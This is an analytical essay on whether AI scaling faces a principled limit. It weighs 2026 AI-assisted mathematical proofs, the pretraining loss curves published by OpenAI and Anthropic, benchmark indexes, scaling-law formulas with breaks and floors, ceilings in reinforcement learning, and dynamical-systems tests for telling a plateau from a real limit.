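If scientific reliability were out of reach, mathematics should be among the hardest fields for AI, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a prominent problem in geometry, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

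Scaling alone did not produce these results. Reasoning models get further training after pretraining and write long chains of thought. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September result on the equations of fluid motion took about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for that proof and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

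Elaborate systems were not always necessary. OpenAI says the model it used on the unit-distance problem was not trained specifically for mathematics or connected to a program that searched through proof strategies. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an observer who noted that two other models, Sol and Fable, have since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. But these models also had training beyond pretraining, so their success does not show what pretraining at a larger scale would have achieved.

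Coveney and Succi explicitly left reasoning models out of their analysis, so the proofs do not refute their narrower claim about pretrained models. The proofs do count against their prediction that systems built from language models were highly unlikely to escape the same problems. Coveney and Succi also suggested a more promising route, in which a language model proposes ideas and other components evaluate them, as happens with computer-checked proofs.

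A model that usually fails can still produce reliable results if a program checks its answers. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 1% of independent attempts and the checker rejects every invalid one. Each additional 230 attempts then cut the chance of having no proof tenfold, and an accepted proof is as reliable as the checker. Drug discovery and medicine have no such checker, so results in mathematics are weak evidence about reliability in those fields. Coveney and Highfield noted in January 2026 that no drug molecule discovered by AI had yet received full regulatory approval.

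A correct proof also may not provide the insight that the critics want from science. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that one of OpenAI's write-ups buries its main idea and that the Lean version gives no understanding. People can sometimes supply the missing insight afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have explained an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

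### What a repaired argument would have to derive

Anyone using the argument to support a principled limit would first have to specify which error they mean, such as the reducible loss or the share of wrong answers on a particular task. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) similarly treats a scaling wall as specific to a task, a resource and a range of budgets.

It would then have to predict the exponent. Heavy tails could help explain the exponent, but probably heavy tails in the data or in problem difficulty rather than in the activations. The theory of skills, for example, gets its power law from the many skills that each appear rarely. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a proof that average success on a set of problems can follow a power law only if the set has a heavy tail of problems that the model almost never solves. If the share of problems with a success rate below p is proportional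 to p^b, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^−b, so b = 0.1 gives an exponent of 0.1, even with a perfect checker.

Other theories already derive exponents from properties of the data. Cagnetta and colleagues did so for two small text collections. Majumdar derives a data exponent of (μ − 1)/ν, where ν describes how quickly the correlations shared between tasks weaken and μ describes how concentrated the useful signal is in the strongest correlations. The formula assumes that both the correlations and the signal follow power laws. A theory based on heavy tails would need similar quantities that researchers could measure before training a model.

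A predicted exponent would still describe only one way of training. Establishing a limit on scaling alone requires a proof like Stone's, showing that no network of a given design, trained on a given objective, can improve faster at any size. An argument for a limit on scientific reliability would also have to cover models that can test their answers, and show that for some important class of questions testing requires too many resources or is too unreliable.

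## The slow years of pretraining and the speed-up of 2026

Coveney and Succi argued from theory, but people also debated what was happening inside the AI companies. In late 2024, journalists and some prominent researchers said that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing large gains. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures that allow a partial check of that claim.

### Reports of a wall

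In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported similar results for new models at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered this confirmation of the prediction in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall.

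Sutskever said at a conference that December that one reason was that computation keeps growing, but there is only one internet to train on. In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, then its largest model. It was expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within five months. By November 2025, Sutskever was describing the years since 2020 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research.

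These statements treated three claims as one: that recent pretraining runs had disappointed, that the loss could not fall much further, and that AI progress as a whole would slow. The first can be true without the other two.

### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's pretraining losses going back to 2022. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on development. The losses were measured on base models, before any reinforcement learning, using a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The table uses the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and adds the geometric mean probability that each loss implies for the correct tokens.

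| Model | Loss in nats per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

(Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 was for general text and a different set of tokens, so it does not belong on this scale.)

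*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Loss began to improve with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. OpenAI also has an internal model with a still lower loss.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models. They left the internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

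The factor of seven is less certain than the change of direction. METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The first line also averages over an uneven period. It falls by 0.022 a year, or about 0.07 to 0.09 over three or four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for 0.08. OpenAI's ordinary models therefore made almost no progress on this measure after GPT-4 until 2026. The second line cannot continue for long, because starting from 0.76 it would reach the floor, wherever that lies, in under five years.

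GPT-4.5 was an exception to the flat stretch. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that it scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI didn't release until 2026. So the one clearly bigger model of the slow years also had a clearly lower loss. This is evidence against the idea that scale had stopped working by 2025, although GPT-4.5 may also have had better data and methods. OpenAI's problem seems to have been that the model cost too much for what it could do.

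### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The article is by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, and shows the loss falling over time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, reports METR's reading of the two curves. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

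A limit set by language, or by training transformers to predict the next token, should have held back both companies. If Anthropic's loss kept falling through the years when OpenAI's did not, something at OpenAI more likely caused its plateau.

The shapes of the curves are roughly comparable, but their values are not, because the companies measured loss on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if a model's total loss on a 1,000-token file of code is 910 nats, its loss is 0.91 per token. If another tokenizer splits the file into 1,200 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss is 0.76 per token. The model predicts the file no better, but its loss per token has dropped by as much as OpenAI's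 did from GPT-4 to the company's mathematical breakthroughs. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem.

### What the dates leave out

Both companies plot loss against time, not against parameters, data or computation. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's record as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, but would still like to see loss plotted against training computation.

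A rough calculation shows how much that missing axis matters. With Chinchilla's published exponents, each halving of the reducible loss, the part above the floor, takes about 100 times the computation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its test code, so the table uses three invented values.

| Assumed floor | Computation for a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 | Computation for a further fall to 0.69 |
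|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 21 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 81 times | 46 times |

These figures are only illustrative, because code may have different exponents from general text, but they show that the drop of 2026 need not violate any scaling law. The drop might have come entirely from using 20 or 80 times the computation with an old method, or entirely from a better method with the same computation. The cause of the slow years is uncertain too, because a scaling law predicts a flat curve for a company that does not increase its effective computation.

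### Explanations for the break

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the plainest explanation, and calls it the hypothesis to beat. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Meanwhile its researchers kept finding improvements, and its stock of chips kept growing. When the company solved its training problems, it could use everything at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The timing also works. About five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was room for several overlapping scale-ups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model, similarly credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and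 other areas.

The numbers are plausible too. If better algorithms cut the required computation by a factor of about 3 a year, as Ord assumed, two years of unused improvements would cut it by a factor of about 9. With a floor of 0.5, reducing the loss to 0.76 takes a factor of 21, so OpenAI would have needed only 2.3 times as much actual computation. A backlog also changes how to interpret METR's two lines. The average fall from GPT-4 to a loss of 0.76 was between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, faster than the slow years suggest and much slower than 2026. If the backlog explanation is right, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the saved improvements.

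According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" was conceivable as soon as 2027. The phrase implies that better methods, and not just bigger runs, drove the improvement of 2026. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, also thought that much of the recent acceleration came from more efficient use of computation. Neither statement gives a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger runs.

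AI may have contributed to the break by speeding up research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that additional research labor from AI has already about doubled the speed of progress. But if the loss falls in proportion to the speed of research, this would make it fall about twice as fast, not seven times. Davidson also thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could later hold back AI-assisted research.

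A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives another reason for caution about this explanation. It compares OpenAI and Anthropic on a general index of benchmark scores. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited the first speed-up to AI assistance, because coding agents were not yet good enough. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may have had the same speed-up later. The comparison concerns benchmark scores, not pretraining loss, so it does not explain OpenAI's curve, but it shows how easily a speed-up from another cause can be mistaken for the effect of AI research assistants.

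Finally, the break could be partly an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve for this reason, but itself considers an artifact possible but unlikely. OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which increased the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually encodes the same text in fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the test code took 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. This error would hide progress in 2024 and make the slow years look slower than they were. It would not produce a fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

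OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.15. If the loss on individual tokens varies by about 2 nats, the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a typical error of 0.02. Tokens from the same file are not independent, which makes the error larger, but every model was tested on the same code, so much of the error cancels when models are compared. A more serious problem is that newer models may have trained on more code, which would improve their predictions on this test more than their predictions of text in general. Ord has raised this objection as well.

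Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against it. He measured the losses of openly available models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and his conclusions hardly changed with the choice of text. This makes code a reasonable test in general, but his results can't show what OpenAI put into its training data in 2026.

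More data could separate these explanations, which may all be partly true.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Delayed research | When each improvement was ready and when OpenAI first used it in a large run, and whether the fall slows in 2027 |
| More computation | Parameters, tokens and training operations for each of the 13 models |
| Better methods | Losses of the 2023 and 2026 methods at equal computation, over a range of sizes |
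| AI help with research | The rate of new improvements before and after researchers adopted AI agents, at several companies |
| Measurement | Loss per byte for all the models on several large, recent collections, including prose |

The third row matters most for the question of what scaling alone can achieve. If the 2023 method still improved along its old power law when trained at 2026 scale, the slow years were a pause in scaling. If its loss levelled off while the new method's loss kept falling, the old method had a limit that the new method removed. A chart of loss by date would look the same in both cases.

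### Ability at a fixed loss

AI still advanced quickly during the slow years of pretraining. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The table gives scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Release | ECI | Base-model loss |
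|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128 | Similar to o3's |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137 | Lower, about the same as GPT-5.5's |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | Similar to GPT-4o's |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152 | Little different from GPT-4's |

GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 18 points higher. Epoch estimates that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so this gap is more than a year of progress. The difference is that o3 is a thinking model, and a base model's loss cannot reflect its reinforcement learning or its chains of thought. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model but no reasoning training, and it scored about 9 points above GPT-4o and about 10 below o3.

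Progress on the index sped up during the plateau. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 on as in the two years before. Another Epoch AI study, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which reasoning models appeared to drive. Kaplan likewise reports from inside a company that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ability, on the ECI among other measures, with almost no change in loss.

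The index's points are not equal steps in ability, because their spacing depends on a statistical model and on which benchmarks people choose to build. Many of those benchmarks test mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best, so the 18 points may overstate o3's improvement at other tasks. Still, they are enough to refute the third claim of 2024, that a plateau in pretraining would mean a plateau in AI.

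Ivanov estimated how much progress can continue at a fixed loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its base model, corrected for differences between tokenizers. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (interval 35% to 75%) would remain if the loss stopped falling.

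The other half of the gains came with lower losses, so pretraining still mattered. But the estimate does not measure how much of the lower loss came from scale, and a regression on 19 models can't cleanly separate two things that both change with time. Ivanov also doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if companies could not lower the loss and had to put all their effort into later training.

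### Why the measures disagree

METR found no change of trend corresponding to the break of 2026 in either the ECI or an index of its own. If a lower pretraining loss makes models more capable, the break should also appear in these measures of ability. GPT-6 Astra's score is also close to the existing trend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it an ECI of 166, 14 points above GPT-5.2's score less than a year earlier, although Epoch may have recalculated the scale in between.

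Techkoll summarizes an explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested on December 5, 2026. Models differ in their base loss and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those of a chain of thought. A model that gets better at using these tokens can score higher on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes. The balance between these two strengths has varied across OpenAI's models over time. Both indexes let a model write as much as it needs, so they would reflect both strengths, while the loss reflects only the first.

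On this reading, ability could have risen fairly steadily from 2024 to 2026 even as the source of the gains changed. Most of the gains would have come from better use of long reasoning while the loss was flat, and better base models would have contributed more afterwards. METR's researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that the organization reviews less thoroughly than its reports. One could test it by giving successive models the same fixed number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under a tight limit should follow the loss more closely than scores without a limit, and should show a break in 2026.

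A simpler possibility is that the break in the loss is smaller than it looks. If newer models improved more on OpenAI's code than elsewhere, there would be less of a gap to explain. The two accounts predict different results on other text, so the measurements in the last row of the earlier table would also help distinguish between them.

Even if the loss were measured perfectly, nobody could predict from it which abilities to expect. Pachocki forecasts transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

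### ARC-AGI-3

The fastest visible change of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system copes with unfamiliar situations. The test consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, and the leading models scored under 1%.

OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% when it announced GPT-6 Astra, up from a best result of almost zero less than a year earlier.

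A change that fast counts heavily against the view that these systems can only repeat patterns from their training text. It is weak evidence about what scaling alone can achieve, because OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

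## How to tell a real limit from a pause

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved for about three years before it fell quickly in 2026, and nobody could have told from the flat stretch alone whether it would end. Such questions can rarely be settled from a curve because, as with the entropy of English, formulas with very different lower limits can fit the same measurements.

Let C be the training computation, in multiples of the smallest run, and compare two invented laws:

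loss = C^−0.05

loss = 0.3 + 0.7 × C^−0.078

| Computation (C) | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.3 |

From C = 1 to C = 1,000, the two laws never differ by more than 1%. They differ by 1.6% at 10,000 and by 4% at 100,000. If repeated runs vary by about 1%, a researcher would need 10 to 100 times more computation to see which law is right, even though one allows unlimited progress and the other stops at 0.3.

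### Curves with breaks

Both of these laws assume that the same rule holds at every scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, drop this assumption and join several power laws smoothly together. With a single break, their formula is

y = a + b × x^−c0 × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f)

Here x is the resource, y is the loss or error, and a is the floor. Well below the break at d, the last factor is almost 1, and the distance from the floor falls as x^−c0. Well above the break, it falls as x^−(c0 + c1). The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Progress speeds up at the break if c1 is positive and stops there if c1 equals −c0.

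Suppose progress with an exponent of 0.05 stops at d = 1 million, and the floor a is zero. With a gradual break (f = 1), the loss at a scale of 100,000 is 0.5% above the old trend, which careful measurements might detect. With a sharp break (f = 0.1), the difference is less than one part in a trillion.

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones on existing scaling data. Theirs gave the best forecasts on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while no other formula was best on more than 14% of either. But with enough breaks their formula can fit any smooth curve, so we can learn little about the mechanism from a good fit.

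Caballero and colleagues' experiment on adding four-digit numbers shows how hard it is to foresee a break. They trained small transformers on datasets of different sizes and averaged over a thousand runs at each size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 examples, but they could forecast the rest of the curve only by including results from datasets of at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data up to the break. They know of no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far beyond the data. Either a smooth trend or a plateau could therefore end soon after the last data point.

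In double descent, test error rises as the model or dataset grows, then falls again. The rise meets Coveney and Succi's definition of a wall, even though it is temporary.

Many curves also start flat, near the score of an untrained model, and only later follow a power law. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that the simplest power laws cannot represent this shape. It adds that most forecasting methods give a single best curve without showing how many others fit about as well.

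### Plateaus and jumps that come from the test

Scores can plateau near a test's maximum even while models keep improving. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly start even and triple with each generation. Successive models score 50%, 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%. The gains shrink from 25 points to 3 although the odds improve at a constant rate. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so its successors can gain at most a tenth of a point, however capable they are. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, even a perfect model will level off at about 95%.

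The scoring rule can also make steady progress on individual tokens look like a long plateau followed by a sudden new ability. If an answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets 50% of tokens right scores 0.1%. At 70% it scores 3%, and at 90% it scores 35%.

In 2022 many researchers used "emergent" to describe abilities that seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that much of this suddenness came from how the models were scored. In a large collection of language tasks, over 90% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored arithmetic answers with partial credit, the jumps became smooth improvements.

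Later work complicated this explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models scored no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with a scoring rule that gave partial credit. That same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the specific wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one. So only some jumps are real. Anyone who reports a plateau on a test should check whether it also appears on harder questions and on a measure without a maximum, such as the log probability of the correct answer.

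### Measured ceilings in reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured ceilings most directly in reinforcement learning. In the version used for reasoning, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on such training. They described the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems with an S-shaped curve:

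pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the amount of computation C at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In their longest run, B was 1.7, so by this formula the model had made 76% of its total gain at twice Cmid and would make 98% by ten times Cmid.

That run trained a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 0.645 and correctly predicted the next 50,000. A power law did much worse on the same run. It put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean solving every problem, when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, and at 0.74 when fitted from 5,000 to 50,000 hours.

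Some design choices changed the fitted ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that wrote the solutions and the software that trained on them had computed slightly different token probabilities. A larger model, larger batches and longer solutions also raised it. The last two slowed progress at first, so a short comparison would have made the option with the lower ceiling look better. Other choices, such as how to rescale the rewards, mostly changed how fast the model improved.

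However, the effect of each choice depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the ceilings agreed to within 0.02, the margin of error between repeated runs. Even the precision fix made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. The early comparisons used much shorter runs, often around 4,000 GPU-hours, so some of the differences in their ceilings may also come from extrapolating too far.

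These ceilings describe one model trained repeatedly on one set of about 50,000 problems, so they don't show how far the training method could go with new problems or a better base model. Fitting an S-curve also means assuming that a ceiling exists, and the fitting program searched only values between 0.45 and 0.80. The successful forecast supports the value of 0.645 for that run, but the fit could not have shown that a run had no ceiling below 100%.

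Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, where the score rises by the same amount each time the computation doubles. Over the first 200 training steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued two runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The run trained only on mathematics followed the formula without a ceiling more closely. The run trained on the 48,000 mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted, both in its average score and on several individual tests.

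Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of this training, that both formulas are close approximations over a limited range. A straight line on such a chart is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling. The line must eventually bend because no score can exceed 100%.

### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

A different kind of ceiling would exist if reinforcement learning could only bring out what the base model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

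1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and reinforcement learning raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 96% of the problems on average, while the trained model solves only half.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

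Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in another test. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. They concluded that the reasoning of current trained models stays within what the base model can already do, whereas imitating a stronger model's solutions can extend a model's reasoning beyond that. They limited this conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might do better.

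Several groups replied. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that much longer training increased the number of problems a model could solve, especially where the base model had been weak. Xumeng Wen and colleagues found that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

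Cheng and colleagues found both effects in their 2026 experiments. The most common result was that training raised the score for one attempt but lowered it for 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had described. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

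Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to sort solutions by their main strategy, taking 16 attempts per question from both the base model and the trained model. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's attempts used a faster search.

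This does not prove that the strategies were new to the model. A strategy that the base model uses in 1% of attempts has about an 85% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues' theory shows that coverage can rise or fall merely because training changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has.

The question also has no sharp answer, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text. With enough attempts, any model would eventually write any proof. In practice, it matters whether training can turn a success rate of one in a billion into one in ten. These experiments don't rule that out, but they show that more training of the same kind can narrow the range of problems a model solves. A higher score on single attempts therefore doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of ability.

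### What a convincing case would need

A strong argument that scaling faces a limit in principle, and not a pause, would have four parts:

1. A lower bound on the loss or error for every method in a clearly stated class, at any size.
2. Evidence that the assumptions behind the bound hold for real data and real models.
3. A prediction of where progress will stop, made before the measurements.
4. A plateau at that point which recurs in different laboratories and survives changes of data, training objective, optimizer, architecture and thinking time.

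Predicting a limit in advance matters because almost any theory can explain a plateau afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues predicted where their scaling laws should break down, which let others test the prediction and trace it largely to a flawed training recipe.

The changes described in the last part help identify the cause of a plateau. If a new optimizer ends it, the old optimizer was responsible, and if longer thinking ends it, the model was using too few computing steps. A limit on scaling alone can be real for one design even if a new design removes it. But anyone who attributes a plateau to language itself has to show that it persists across designs.

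The table applies these tests to the main limits proposed so far.

| Proposed limit | What the lower bound covers | Do the assumptions hold? | Prediction of its position | What moves or removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of text | Every predictor | Roughly, though text changes over time | Very uncertain | More context |
| Chaos | Every predictor | For systems with known equations, not for text | Calculable from Lyapunov exponents | Better measurements |
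| Small exponents | Every method, if the data are known only to be smooth | Not shown for text | Successful for two small text collections | Structure in the data; sometimes a new design |
| Fixed number of layers | All such transformers, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Yes, apart from the conjecture | Small models need more layers for longer inputs, as predicted | Written steps, more layers |
| Facts without a pattern | Calibrated models | Roughly, for base models | Error rate follows from the share of facts seen once | Abstaining, looking facts up |
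| Parity with secret positions | Training that averages over many examples | Yes, but unclear for practical tasks | Failure at around 30 bits | Intermediate steps |
| Signal loss across layers | None; the theory describes random networks | Only for plain networks | Correct, after measuring one factor | Residual connections |
| Model collapse | Repeated training without the original data | Only if developers discard that data | Matches small experiments | Keeping the data, checking the output |
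| Reinforcement learning ceilings | None | No bound to test | Correct up to twice the computation | Larger models, longer solutions |
| OpenAI's flat loss before 2026 | None | No bound to test | None | Unknown, but it ended in 2026 |

The last two rows are based on curves that no theorem supports. The limit set by the entropy of text has the most general proof, but its value is the hardest to measure.

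### Tests from dynamical systems theory

Dynamical systems theory could help distinguish a real limit from a pause even where it supplies no bound. For example, it could help determine whether a stalled training run is near a saddle, which it will eventually leave, or has reached an attractor.

The slope of the loss is close to zero at both a real limit and a pause, but the curvature differs. The two-layer network described earlier has weights a and b, one feature of strength s and the loss ½(s − ab)². When both weights are zero, the loss has a curvature of −s in the direction where a and b grow together, so the loss falls in that direction and training will escape. Once ab equals s, no direction has negative curvature, and a small push away from the solution does not lead to a lower loss.

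This test can fail in deeper networks. With three layers and the loss ½(s − abc)², the curvature at zero is zero in every direction, although the loss still falls if all three weights grow together. A researcher who looked only for negative curvature would mistake this saddle for a real limit. In large models, a few directions of weakly negative curvature are also hard to find among billions. A researcher could also disturb the weights slightly and continue training, but if the loss returns to the same value after a short wait, it may just need more time to fall.

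In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues tried the first approach on small networks. They located points where the slope was zero and found that those with higher loss had a larger share of downward directions. An optimizer designed to follow such directions kept reducing the error where ordinary training had stalled. These results support the view that many plateaus within a training run are saddles, but they do not cover plateaus between successive models.

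Another use would be to recognize warning signs. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a transition, which researchers call critical slowing down. The rule that introduced dynamical systems shows this if an adjustable number r replaces its factor of 1.5:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

The fixed point above zero is stable for r between 1 and 3. A small gap between the state and that point halves in one step at r = 1.5, about 7 steps at r = 1.1, and about 69 steps at r = 1.01. At r = 1 the fixed point merges with zero. Someone who didn't know the rule could still see the transition coming, because random disturbances would last longer and add up to larger swings.

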